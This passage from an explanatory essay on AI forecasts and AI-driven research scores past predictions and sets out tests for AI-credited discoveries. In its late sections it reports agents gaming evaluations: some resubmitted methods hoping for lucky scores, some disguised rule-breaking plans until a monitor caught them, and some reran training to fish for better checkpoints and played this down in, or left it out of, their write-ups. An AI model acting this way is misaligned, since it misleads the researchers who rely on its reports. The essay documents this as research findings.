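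The figure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as people usually differ, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. For the November result, that would put the true value anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Cotra's guess of 100 hours would still be too high, and the January forecast could be too high or too low.

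Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and, with some uncertainty, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. If Cotra's test is still unmet on 31 December, the outcome will be the one Cotra thought most likely.

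### The record

| Date and forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958, Simon and Newell | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1968 | Missed | No appointed judge |
| 2016, Kitano | Goal: a Nobel-worthy discovery made "fully or highly autonomously" | 2050 | Open | No verdict yet |
| 2022, Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | AI wins olympiad gold: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | End of 2025 | Happened in July 2025 | Olympiad officials, who marked the answers |
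| October 2023, State of AI Report | Self-improving agents "crush SOTA in a complex environment" | October 2024 | Missed | The forecasters |
| October 2024, State of AI Report | "A research paper generated by an AI Scientist is accepted" at a major conference or workshop | October 2025 | Happened, at a workshop | The forecasters |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* | A set of figures for AI progress in 2025 | End of 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | The forecasters |
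| June 2025, Altman | 2026 "will likely see" systems that "can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Happened in mathematics | No appointed judge |
| August 2025, METR's pilot | Six years' progress in two: 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Before 2029 | Open | No verdict yet |
| October 2025, State of AI Report | Agents make "a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end" | October 2026 | Partly right | The forecasters |
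| November 2025, OpenAI | AI will be "capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Happened, with larger ones too | No appointed judge |
| January 2026, Cotra | Longest time horizon: median of 24 hours | 31 December 2026 | 27 hours in November, on changed tasks | METR, where Cotra works |
| May 2026, Clark | AI and people together make a Nobel prize-winning discovery (paraphrase) | May 2027 | Open | No verdict yet |
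| October 2026, State of AI Report | "An autonomous AI team beats human-led model research" | October 2027 | Open | The forecasters, in 2027 |

### Scoring a forecast

Counting hits and misses is a crude measure, because a forecaster who gave an event 51% and one who gave it 99% get the same credit when it happens. The Brier score accounts for the stated probability. For a single forecast it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is that probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all their forecasts. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

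| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (superforecasters) | 2.3% | Yes | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (experts) | 8.6% | Yes | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 |
| Time horizon above about 40 hours in 2026 (Cotra) | 20% | No, if nothing changes by 31 December | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| AI research almost fully automated in 2026 (Cotra) | 10% | No, if nothing changes by 31 December | (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 |

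Bad luck does not explain well why the superforecasters scored poorly on the olympiad question, because they did badly on other AI questions in the tournament too. Across four tests of AI, including the olympiad, they gave an average probability of just under 10% to what actually happened. The olympiad score alone would prove little, since about one in 43 events given a 2.3% probability should happen. Cotra's low score of 0.01 also proves little. It was easy to get, because most dramatic events do not happen in any given year.

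Altman's prediction cannot be given a Brier score because he said "likely" instead of stating a probability. If he meant 90%, the score would be 0.01, and if he meant 55%, it would be 0.20. Had the prediction failed, those scores would have been 0.81 and 0.30. A forecaster who gives no number can therefore claim to have been sure if the prediction succeeds, or to have been hedging if it fails.

Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with the intellect of a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, has the same weakness. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* praised the company for making a prediction at all, then gave a more precise version of it a 6% chance. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, that 6% forecast will have a Brier score of about 0.004, where 0 is perfect, while Anthropic's prediction will go unscored.

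Even a forecast with a clear probability is hard to score if the outcome is in doubt. In August, a model by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. They now think it was. If so, a forecast of 4% gets a Brier score of 0.92, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. But 1.7 is their reading of METR's estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration, from all causes, were only 1.3. In that case, the same forecast scores 0.002.

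### Is there a pattern?

The record only partly supports the conclusion that forecasters underestimate AI on verifiable tasks and overestimate how soon it will work independently or be widely used.

The underestimates are clearest in mathematics. The olympiad and OpenAI's date of 2028 are two examples. Cotra's January forecast is a third. She was about 80% confident that AI would not be able to write a paper from scratch in 2026 that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish. By autumn, agents had proved much more than such a paper would need. Her forecast could be right only if "from scratch" means that the agent must also choose the problem.

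Forecasters do not always underestimate progress on tasks that a program can check. Many coding and other benchmarks can be checked this way, yet forecasts of them were often too high. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best model scored 74.5%. In a survey at the end of 2024, Cotra overestimated 2025 results on every benchmark except a mathematics test. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. They passed that mark about six months later, with Opus 4.6.

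The supposed pattern mostly doesn't hold for adoption, as people seem to have paid for AI sooner than forecasters expected. In the same survey, Cotra expected the leading AI companies' combined annual revenue rate to reach about $17 billion at the end of 2025, and the survey's organisers put it at $30.5 billion. *AI 2027* also slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. Some uses did lag, however. The State of AI Report predicted that AI agents would handle more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, but found no evidence that they had.

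There is more evidence that forecasters overestimated how independently agents would work. The agents predicted to outdo every rival in 2023 did not, the prediction of end-to-end discovery in 2025 received half marks, and OpenAI's research intern still needed frequent human help with longer tasks. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Designing a good test takes research judgement, and no program can quickly score the result.

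These cases are few, and they overlap because a handful of companies built most of the systems involved. Even if forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction, three errors in a row would all be overestimates one time in eight. An overestimate may also be wrong only about timing. State of AI says its own misses got the timing wrong more often than the direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. It marked the prediction a miss a year later, but the prediction subsequently came true.

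### Which forecasts people remember, and who gains

Simon and Newell's prediction is famous partly because it failed so badly. People rarely repeat modest forecasts that came true, or failed forecasts by obscure people. Lists of well-known predictions therefore overrepresent spectacular errors and lucky guesses, and anyone can pick examples from them to defend or attack today's forecasts.

Past forecasts are best judged from a complete list that the forecasters cannot edit afterwards. The State of AI Report (2026) comes close, with 69 graded predictions since 2018, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. For the 16 research predictions made up to 2024, the rate with half credit was 63%. The forecasters acknowledge that they grade themselves and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial verdicts.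 Five of the ten verdicts in 2026 were partial, the most in any year. The forecasters also prefer to predict unusual events, so a success rate of about half is better than it sounds. It is still a useful base rate for judging a confident one-year prediction from a well-informed person.

Company forecasters have a reason to promise too much, because investors and new staff respond to a prediction when they hear it, while the consequences of missing it come later and are usually small. Clark spoke openly about this in October while introducing the speech to the International Monetary Fund, when he described being both "a narrator of what is happening in AI" and one of the people causing it. Anthropic had gone public by November, so a forecast from one of its founders can now affect its share price.

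Yet not all of the companies' errors fit their self-interest. OpenAI, for example, was too cautious about mathematics. Its staff can also see unreleased models and allocate computing power, so they have better information than outsiders and some control over whether a prediction comes true. Self-interest probably explains the wording of the predictions better than it explains the errors. "Very small discoveries" and "novel insights" sound important but are easy targets to meet, so a company can announce a success in almost any year.

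Independent forecasters also have a stake in what they predict. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, and an early date for automated research makes their case more urgent. But earlier in the year they had reported that events were moving at only 65% of the pace in their scenario, which weakened that case.

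## Checking a result that an AI is said to have found on its own

People who forecast automated research often cite a discovery that a company has credited to an AI. A reader can test such a claim with five questions. Asking them in order saves work, because if the result turns out to be false, the reader doesn't need to check who found it.

| Question | Evidence that settles it | What failure looks like |
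|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | A formal proof of the right statement, or an independent reproduction | A plausible argument with an error in the middle |
| Is it new? | A search by people who know the field's literature | Somebody had already published the answer |
| Does it matter to specialists? | Specialists had tried to get the result, or had ranked the problem in advance | Nobody had worked on the problem, or the AI solved an easier version of it |
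| What did people contribute? | Every prompt and the full logs | A person supplied the decisive idea |
| How many attempts lie behind it? | A count of problems and tries, including the failures | One success out of hundreds of undisclosed attempts |

### Is it correct?

The best evidence in mathematics is a formal proof, which is written in a programming language, usually Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Without one, experts have to read the argument, and AI has made that slower. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, counted 12 or 13 new papers over two months on the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, and told Epoch AI that all but one were nonsense. Litt could not prove that AI had written them but thought the style made it clear. Spotting such a paper used to take ten seconds and now takes a few minutes. The worst one had a reasonable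 introduction, and Litt had to read to the middle to find statements that made no sense.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved, or made progress on, 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer call normal for mathematics at this level in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The withdrawals and repairs affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. The true share of flawed manuscripts may be higher, because nobody can read hundreds of research papers closely in four days.

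Errors also spread when results build on one another. One of the manuscripts is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three arguments had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

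Formal proofs remove most of this doubt. In October, Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof. The Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, put the share of papers at about 45% in November. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the code. A person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem, and Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so for the release. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) also warns that Lean could contain obscure bugs that an AI might exploit.

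The formal statement is sometimes short enough to leave little room for doubt. The most striking manuscript in the release concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved the weaker result that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The formal statement of this result takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library. An outsider has repeated the check.

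Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the full hypothesis. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge first released the proof as millions of lines of Lean code without a written paper. The proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, far more than anyone could referee, but the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library verified it within a day.

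### Is it new?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a misrepresentation because GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. The website had marked the problems "open", which meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post after a backlash, which eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* mentions.

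The solutions were correct, so checking only for correctness would have missed the mistake. GPT-5 had also been useful, since finding an obscure paper can save a mathematician weeks. OpenAI's staff mistakenly treated a label on a website as proof that nobody had solved the problem, and an email to Bloom would have corrected them. In 2026 a later OpenAI model, tested on another collection of Erdős problems, did produce a new proof, which settled the unit distance problem after 80 years.

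A new result can consist largely of known techniques and results. The mathematician Terence Tao told Patel, in *Terence Tao*, that the typical AI solution to an Erdős problem combined an obscure technique with another result from the literature. People work this way too. Tao said existing methods can usually handle about 80% of the problem in a paper for a top journal, and the mathematicians have to invent something for the rest. He had not yet seen AI invent the missing part, but he was speaking before the results of autumn 2026.

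Novelty is hardest to judge when several groups are working on a problem at once. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The question is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for the answer, and no one had published a solution before. But Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* traces the general method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had used that method, with the help of AI, to make a simpler set of equations blow up, and published their result the day before OpenAI's announcement.

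OpenAI dates its solution to 5 September, so its agents can't have copied the version that Buckmaster and Alpöge published on the 7th. But the two had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account, in which OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data but didn't answer the question about training. The account doesn't show that the drafts reached the model. Still, a literature search is not enough to establish that an AI found a result on its own when its developer also runs the tools in which other researchers keep their unpublished work.

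### Does it matter to specialists?

The most convincing evidence that a result is important dates from before the AI found it, when nobody had a reason to exaggerate. For example, *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (Häggström, 2026) links to five of OpenAI's manuscripts on percolation theory, the study of how connected clusters form in random networks. Häggström worked hard on the problems they address in the 1990s and early 2000s but failed to solve them.

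The age of a problem is much weaker evidence. By the time of Tao's interview, AI had helped solve about 50 Erdős problems, almost all of which had essentially no literature. Erdős had posed them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually. Litt calls a conjecture "mildly interesting" if somebody has stated it in print, at least one person really cared about it and, ideally, someone has spent a few hours on it. Some old problems would barely meet that low standard.

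Epoch AI tries to judge the importance of open problems in advance, sorting its collection into tiers of significance on the advice of mathematicians. Leech and colleagues instead compared OpenAI's release with a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics and found apparent proofs for 90 of them. AI drew up that ranking, though, so it is weaker evidence of what mathematicians value than Epoch AI's tiers are.

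Practical use is a poor test in this field. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 722 manuscripts. One contains a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but the improvement is so slight that Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it soon. Aaronson still thinks some of the ideas would be useful once mathematicians understood them.

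The Riemann hypothesis is important by any standard. The Navier–Stokes solution meets the formal standard because it answers the Clay Institute's question as worded in 2000. That wording allows an external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's system found a contrived force that makes the equations blow up. Most specialists had wanted to know whether the equations could blow up without such a force. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett. Three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's solution stops working if the force is removed.

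The official wording was public for 26 years, so OpenAI did not choose an easy definition after the fact. The result should still count as major, since the question had been open for about 90 years. But even a carefully written test can have a loophole, and a system that makes thousands of attempts has many chances to find it.

### What did people contribute?

A developer can settle whether an AI found a result on its own by publishing every prompt and the full logs. Announcements usually include much less, so readers have to compare accounts from people with a stake in how the credit is divided.

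According to OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes work, which Willison quotes, its staff heard rumours on 1 September that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. They then set their system to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The system used 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), and they reached a solution about 88 hours after the first ones started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours turning the argument into a formal proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the proof as the product of "an internal OpenAI system".

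On this account, people chose the problem and the agents did the mathematics, which fits level 4 (the single prompt) on the scale of autonomy set out earlier. That rating holds only if the first prompts didn't suggest a method and nobody redirected the agents during the 88 hours. If staff steered the work even a few times, the result drops to level 2. Rumours that somebody had just solved a similar problem also helped, because they made it much easier to commit 10,000 agents to this one. But the rumours helped people decide where to use computing power, and level 4 leaves that choice to people.

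*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a note in which Alpöge describes a very different process for the Riemann hypothesis. The work began with a "toy setting", a simpler problem in which two quite different ideas worked together. Alpöge planned to combine those ideas and, in the note's words, "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". Claude then took over more and more of the work and, Alpöge writes, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof builds long chains of a standard construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested how long the chains should be, a choice Alpöge expects to astonish other mathematicians.

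That is level 2, supervised work, because a person picked the problem, planned the approach and steered. Alpöge works for Anthropic and has a reason to give Claude generous credit, which makes the admission of having guided it more believable. Few people could have given that kind of guidance. Although the Riemann proof is the greater result, it is therefore weaker evidence of autonomy, and a forecaster who cites it as a discovery AI made by itself is mistaken. It is much better evidence of how far an expert can get with an agent. By Alpöge's timeline, the work took less than six weeks, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the proof on 16 November.

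OpenAI says it gave one prompt to one agent for most of the 722 manuscripts, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). A prompt can be one line that states the problem or several pages that explain how to attack it, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. If those ten are typical and the model itself could tell which of its answers were right, these results reach level 4. If staff had to sort the good answers from the bad, the results are at level 3, unsteered work. The zeta function result needs a separate rating because OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure.

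Help with presentation matters less. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that, for an earlier release in August, people worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. If the arguments were complete before this work began, the writing did not determine the result.

### How many attempts lie behind it?

Tao complains that people see only the successes when AI discoveries are reported. When researchers ran AI tools on the Erdős problems systematically, the tools solved any given problem about 1% or 2% of the time. "It's just that they can buy scale, and you just pick the winners," he told Patel. He expected the same to happen with famous problems. An AI would get lucky with one and attract a lot of publicity, and then mathematicians would try the tool on their own favourite problems and find that it nearly always failed.

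The August release shows why the number of failures matters. OpenAI announced ten results and estimated that finding them took about $2,000 of computing, or $200 each. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on a social network, repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get those ten. If the rumour is right and each failure cost as much as a success, the total was about $100,000, or $10,000 per result.

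In October OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported. It published results on 372 of them, or about 9.3%. By OpenAI's own grading, 63% of the 372 are full solutions, and the model solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions make up about 5.9% of the problems attempted.

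The 9% figure is how often the model produced something OpenAI considered worth publishing, on one list of problems and mostly with a single prompt. The model's chance of solving another problem could be higher or lower, depending on how hard that problem is compared with those on the list. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, but nobody can tell whether the model did worse this time without knowing how the two sets of problems compare in difficulty.

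The rate also doesn't measure how often the model is right when it claims to have solved a problem. On the other 3,600 or so problems, it may have reported that it had failed, or it may have written thousands of convincing but false proofs that someone had to weed out. A mathematician could work with a model that reports its failures, but would waste months on one that produces false proofs. Because people supplied all 4,000 problems, the rate doesn't show whether the model can find a question worth asking. It also doesn't show whether success on such problems carries over to AI research.

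Counting the failures also raises the cost per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for each result. If each failed attempt took as long, each published result needed about 32 hours in total. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of three hours at $100 to $1,000, so the full cost would be about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. That is still cheap for a solution that specialists had failed to find.

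Marcus (2026) objected the next day, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, that "We know nothing about the failure rate", although OpenAI had given the number of problems attempted. Marcus had a stronger case in complaining that outsiders did not know the procedure behind the results.

A full list of the attempted problems, with the failures marked, would answer a good part of Tao's objection. Mathematicians could see whether the successes cluster in a few fields or among neglected problems, and could try the failures again with the next model. The list would also need to give the number of tries for each problem. A model with a 2% chance of success on each independent try will solve 9.6% of a list if it gets five tries at every problem, so repetition alone could lift a model from Tao's rate to OpenAI's. Mathematicians still wouldn't know if the model had done badly on other lists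 that the company never mentioned.

A list of test problems kept by an outside group deals with most of these difficulties. Tao wanted a standard set of challenge problems so that nobody has to rely on companies to report their own failures. Epoch AI has a collection much like this. Epoch tests leading models around the time of their release, sets a fixed limit on how much text each attempt may produce, and counts a solution in its headline total only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

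A single famous problem can also avoid part of the objection. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that earlier successes might have come from AI solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign, more often than any other problem. Navier–Stokes fits the sceptical reading better, because OpenAI's agents attempted every open Millennium problem and the one OpenAI announced they had solved was the one with a loophole.

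### Kosmos and results that no program can check

Outside mathematics, the first two questions are much harder to answer, as Kosmos shows. Kosmos is an AI system for analysing scientific data, which Mitchener and colleagues described in *Kosmos* (2025). A person gives it a dataset and a broad objective. For up to 12 hours, its agents repeatedly analyse the data and search the literature in parallel, pool their findings and form hypotheses. In an average run, they execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes a report that links every statement to the code or paper behind it.

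Those links let readers check each statement separately. Independent scientists did so and judged 79.4% accurate. The rate was about 86% for statements based on data analysis and 82% for those based on the literature, but only 58% for those in which Kosmos combined the evidence into an interpretation. Even at the overall rate, if errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on five statements has only a 32% chance that all five are accurate.

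Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven discoveries. Three of them match findings that human researchers had already made but had released only as preprints or not at all, and Kosmos did not have access to those manuscripts during its runs. These matches are good evidence that Kosmos can reach correct conclusions, though a preprint might have been in the training data of the language models it uses. They also mean that these three discoveries were not new.

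The other four are supposed to be new, so there is no earlier human result to compare them with. One is statistical evidence from genetics that high levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. A specialist can search the literature for earlier reports and rerun the code, but that would only confirm that the pattern is in the data. To find out whether the protein protects the heart, someone has to do experiments, which could take years.

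The evidence of importance is also weaker than in mathematics. Scientists who worked with the developers estimated that one long Kosmos run did as much as six months of their own research. This is an estimate of effort, and six months of research can produce a finding that nobody needs. Kosmos is at about level 3 for autonomy. It steers its own analysis, but people set the objective, supply the dataset and choose which findings are worth announcing. Whoever collected the dataset had also already decided what was worth measuring.

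The number of attempts matters even more here than in mathematics, because a statistical finding gets weaker with every other pattern the researcher looked for, while a proof stays valid however many tries it took. Someone who tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one apparent discovery. Kosmos tests many hypotheses in a run, and its developers have said that they often run it several times on the same objective. They have also said that it often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. A complete log would let a statistician correct for all those tests, but a better safeguard is to test the finding again on data that Kosmos has never analysed.

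## What agents have done in AI research so far

Experiments in AI research usually produce a number, such as a model's score on a test. This makes their results easier to check than a claim about heart muscle, but harder to check than a formal proof, because the number can be a fluke or measure the wrong thing. Agents have done best on tasks where people had already dealt with both problems.

### Early systems

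The Tokyo company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that writes whole papers for about $15 each. People gave it working code for a small machine-learning experiment, and it chose its own questions within that area. A simulated review assessed the papers, but it measured only how a paper would look to a reviewer, which is weak evidence of whether anybody can use the finding.

In 2025, with the organisers' consent, Sakana submitted three papers written by the second version of its system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper got an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it before publication, as agreed. Sakana's staff had picked the three from a larger batch and thought none of them good enough for the main conference. Sakana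 says such workshops accept 60% to 70% of submissions, so about two of three average papers would be accepted. The successful paper reported that a training technique had failed to help, which may save other researchers some effort but gave them no method to adopt.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) produced results that Google used. A person gives it a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores any version of the first. In each round, AlphaEvolve prompts a Gemini model to edit an earlier version from its database, with a few other versions included as examples. The evaluator runs and scores the edited program, and AlphaEvolve stores the promising versions for later rounds. It keeps some unusual versions as well as the top scorers, so that the search doesn't get stuck refining one idea. The method can work even if most edits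 are useless, because a bad edit wastes only the time it takes to score.

AlphaEvolve worked on problems chosen by Google's engineers. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. It also made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Those two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. In another test, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for attention, a core operation when a model runs, by up to 32.5%.

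In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, implemented the same idea in a very small program called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. Karpathy left an agent working like this for about two days on a project he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes, and about 20 helped. Those changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers, so they were probably not flukes. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy adopted the changes. Most corrected settings or small oversights, and none was a new way of training models.

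### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the more open task of fixing ten known faults in language models, one at a time. The faults included sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief; deception, in which it states something it knows to be false; and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around its safety training. The models being fixed were small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

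For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, picked a training method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. It had about half an hour on one GPU to train the model. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on. The agent had to finish its paper before it saw the score, so it could not make up a rationale afterwards. The rules banned benchmark data and any training data written by the agents or by a larger model, because a small model can improve just by imitating a better one. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code before each run to enforce these rules.

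On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the extra training, and a perfect score is 1, so a model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is only 40%. A method scores zero if it leaves even one benchmark no better than before. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but the check was fairly lenient because it counted only losses too large to put down to chance.

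For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the baseline in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Using a variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential, since the gains did not carry over when agents optimised for only one.

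For the human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the researchers, according to Anthropic.

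The setup favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and kept the best. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, but the researchers might have fixed this quickly if they had seen the results.

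The experiment is better evidence about cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Excluding GPU costs, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, less than one hour of a researcher's time. When attempts are this cheap and a program can score them, an agent can try many and doesn't need especially good ideas.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they start from a person's idea. They compared 30 runs that began with a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found little difference. Agents in both groups had read the same published research, and the agents' own methods stayed close to it, so the result does not show that agents can do without human ideas. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the methods built on one published approach. An AI judge gave the human ideas on sycophancy a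 novelty score of 36, against 39 for the agents' winning method. When the judge accepted only sufficiently novel methods, the new winner scored 64 for novelty but did worse under Petri than the earlier one. On power seeking, the same requirement led to a method that did much better.

A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, an agent tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 methods became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed others.

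The last experiment came closest to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit, so its score is probably inflated, and Anthropic's training must address far more than ten faults. Still, the result is more encouraging than Wen and colleagues' result in the spring. Their agents closed 97% of the gap on a chat dataset, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000, but the method did not improve a production model. Chen and colleagues do not report that any released model uses their agents' methods.

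### A harder target

Owen tested whether agents could match a real advance in AI research by asking them to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had described SDPO in a recent paper that neither of the models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and had to beat a strong existing method.

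Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that progress seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up.

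Newer models that were probably trained on the SDPO paper still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method derived from a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. So a lack of ideas cannot fully explain the shortfall. However, the test covers only one discovery, and agents might do better on another.

### Tests of research judgement

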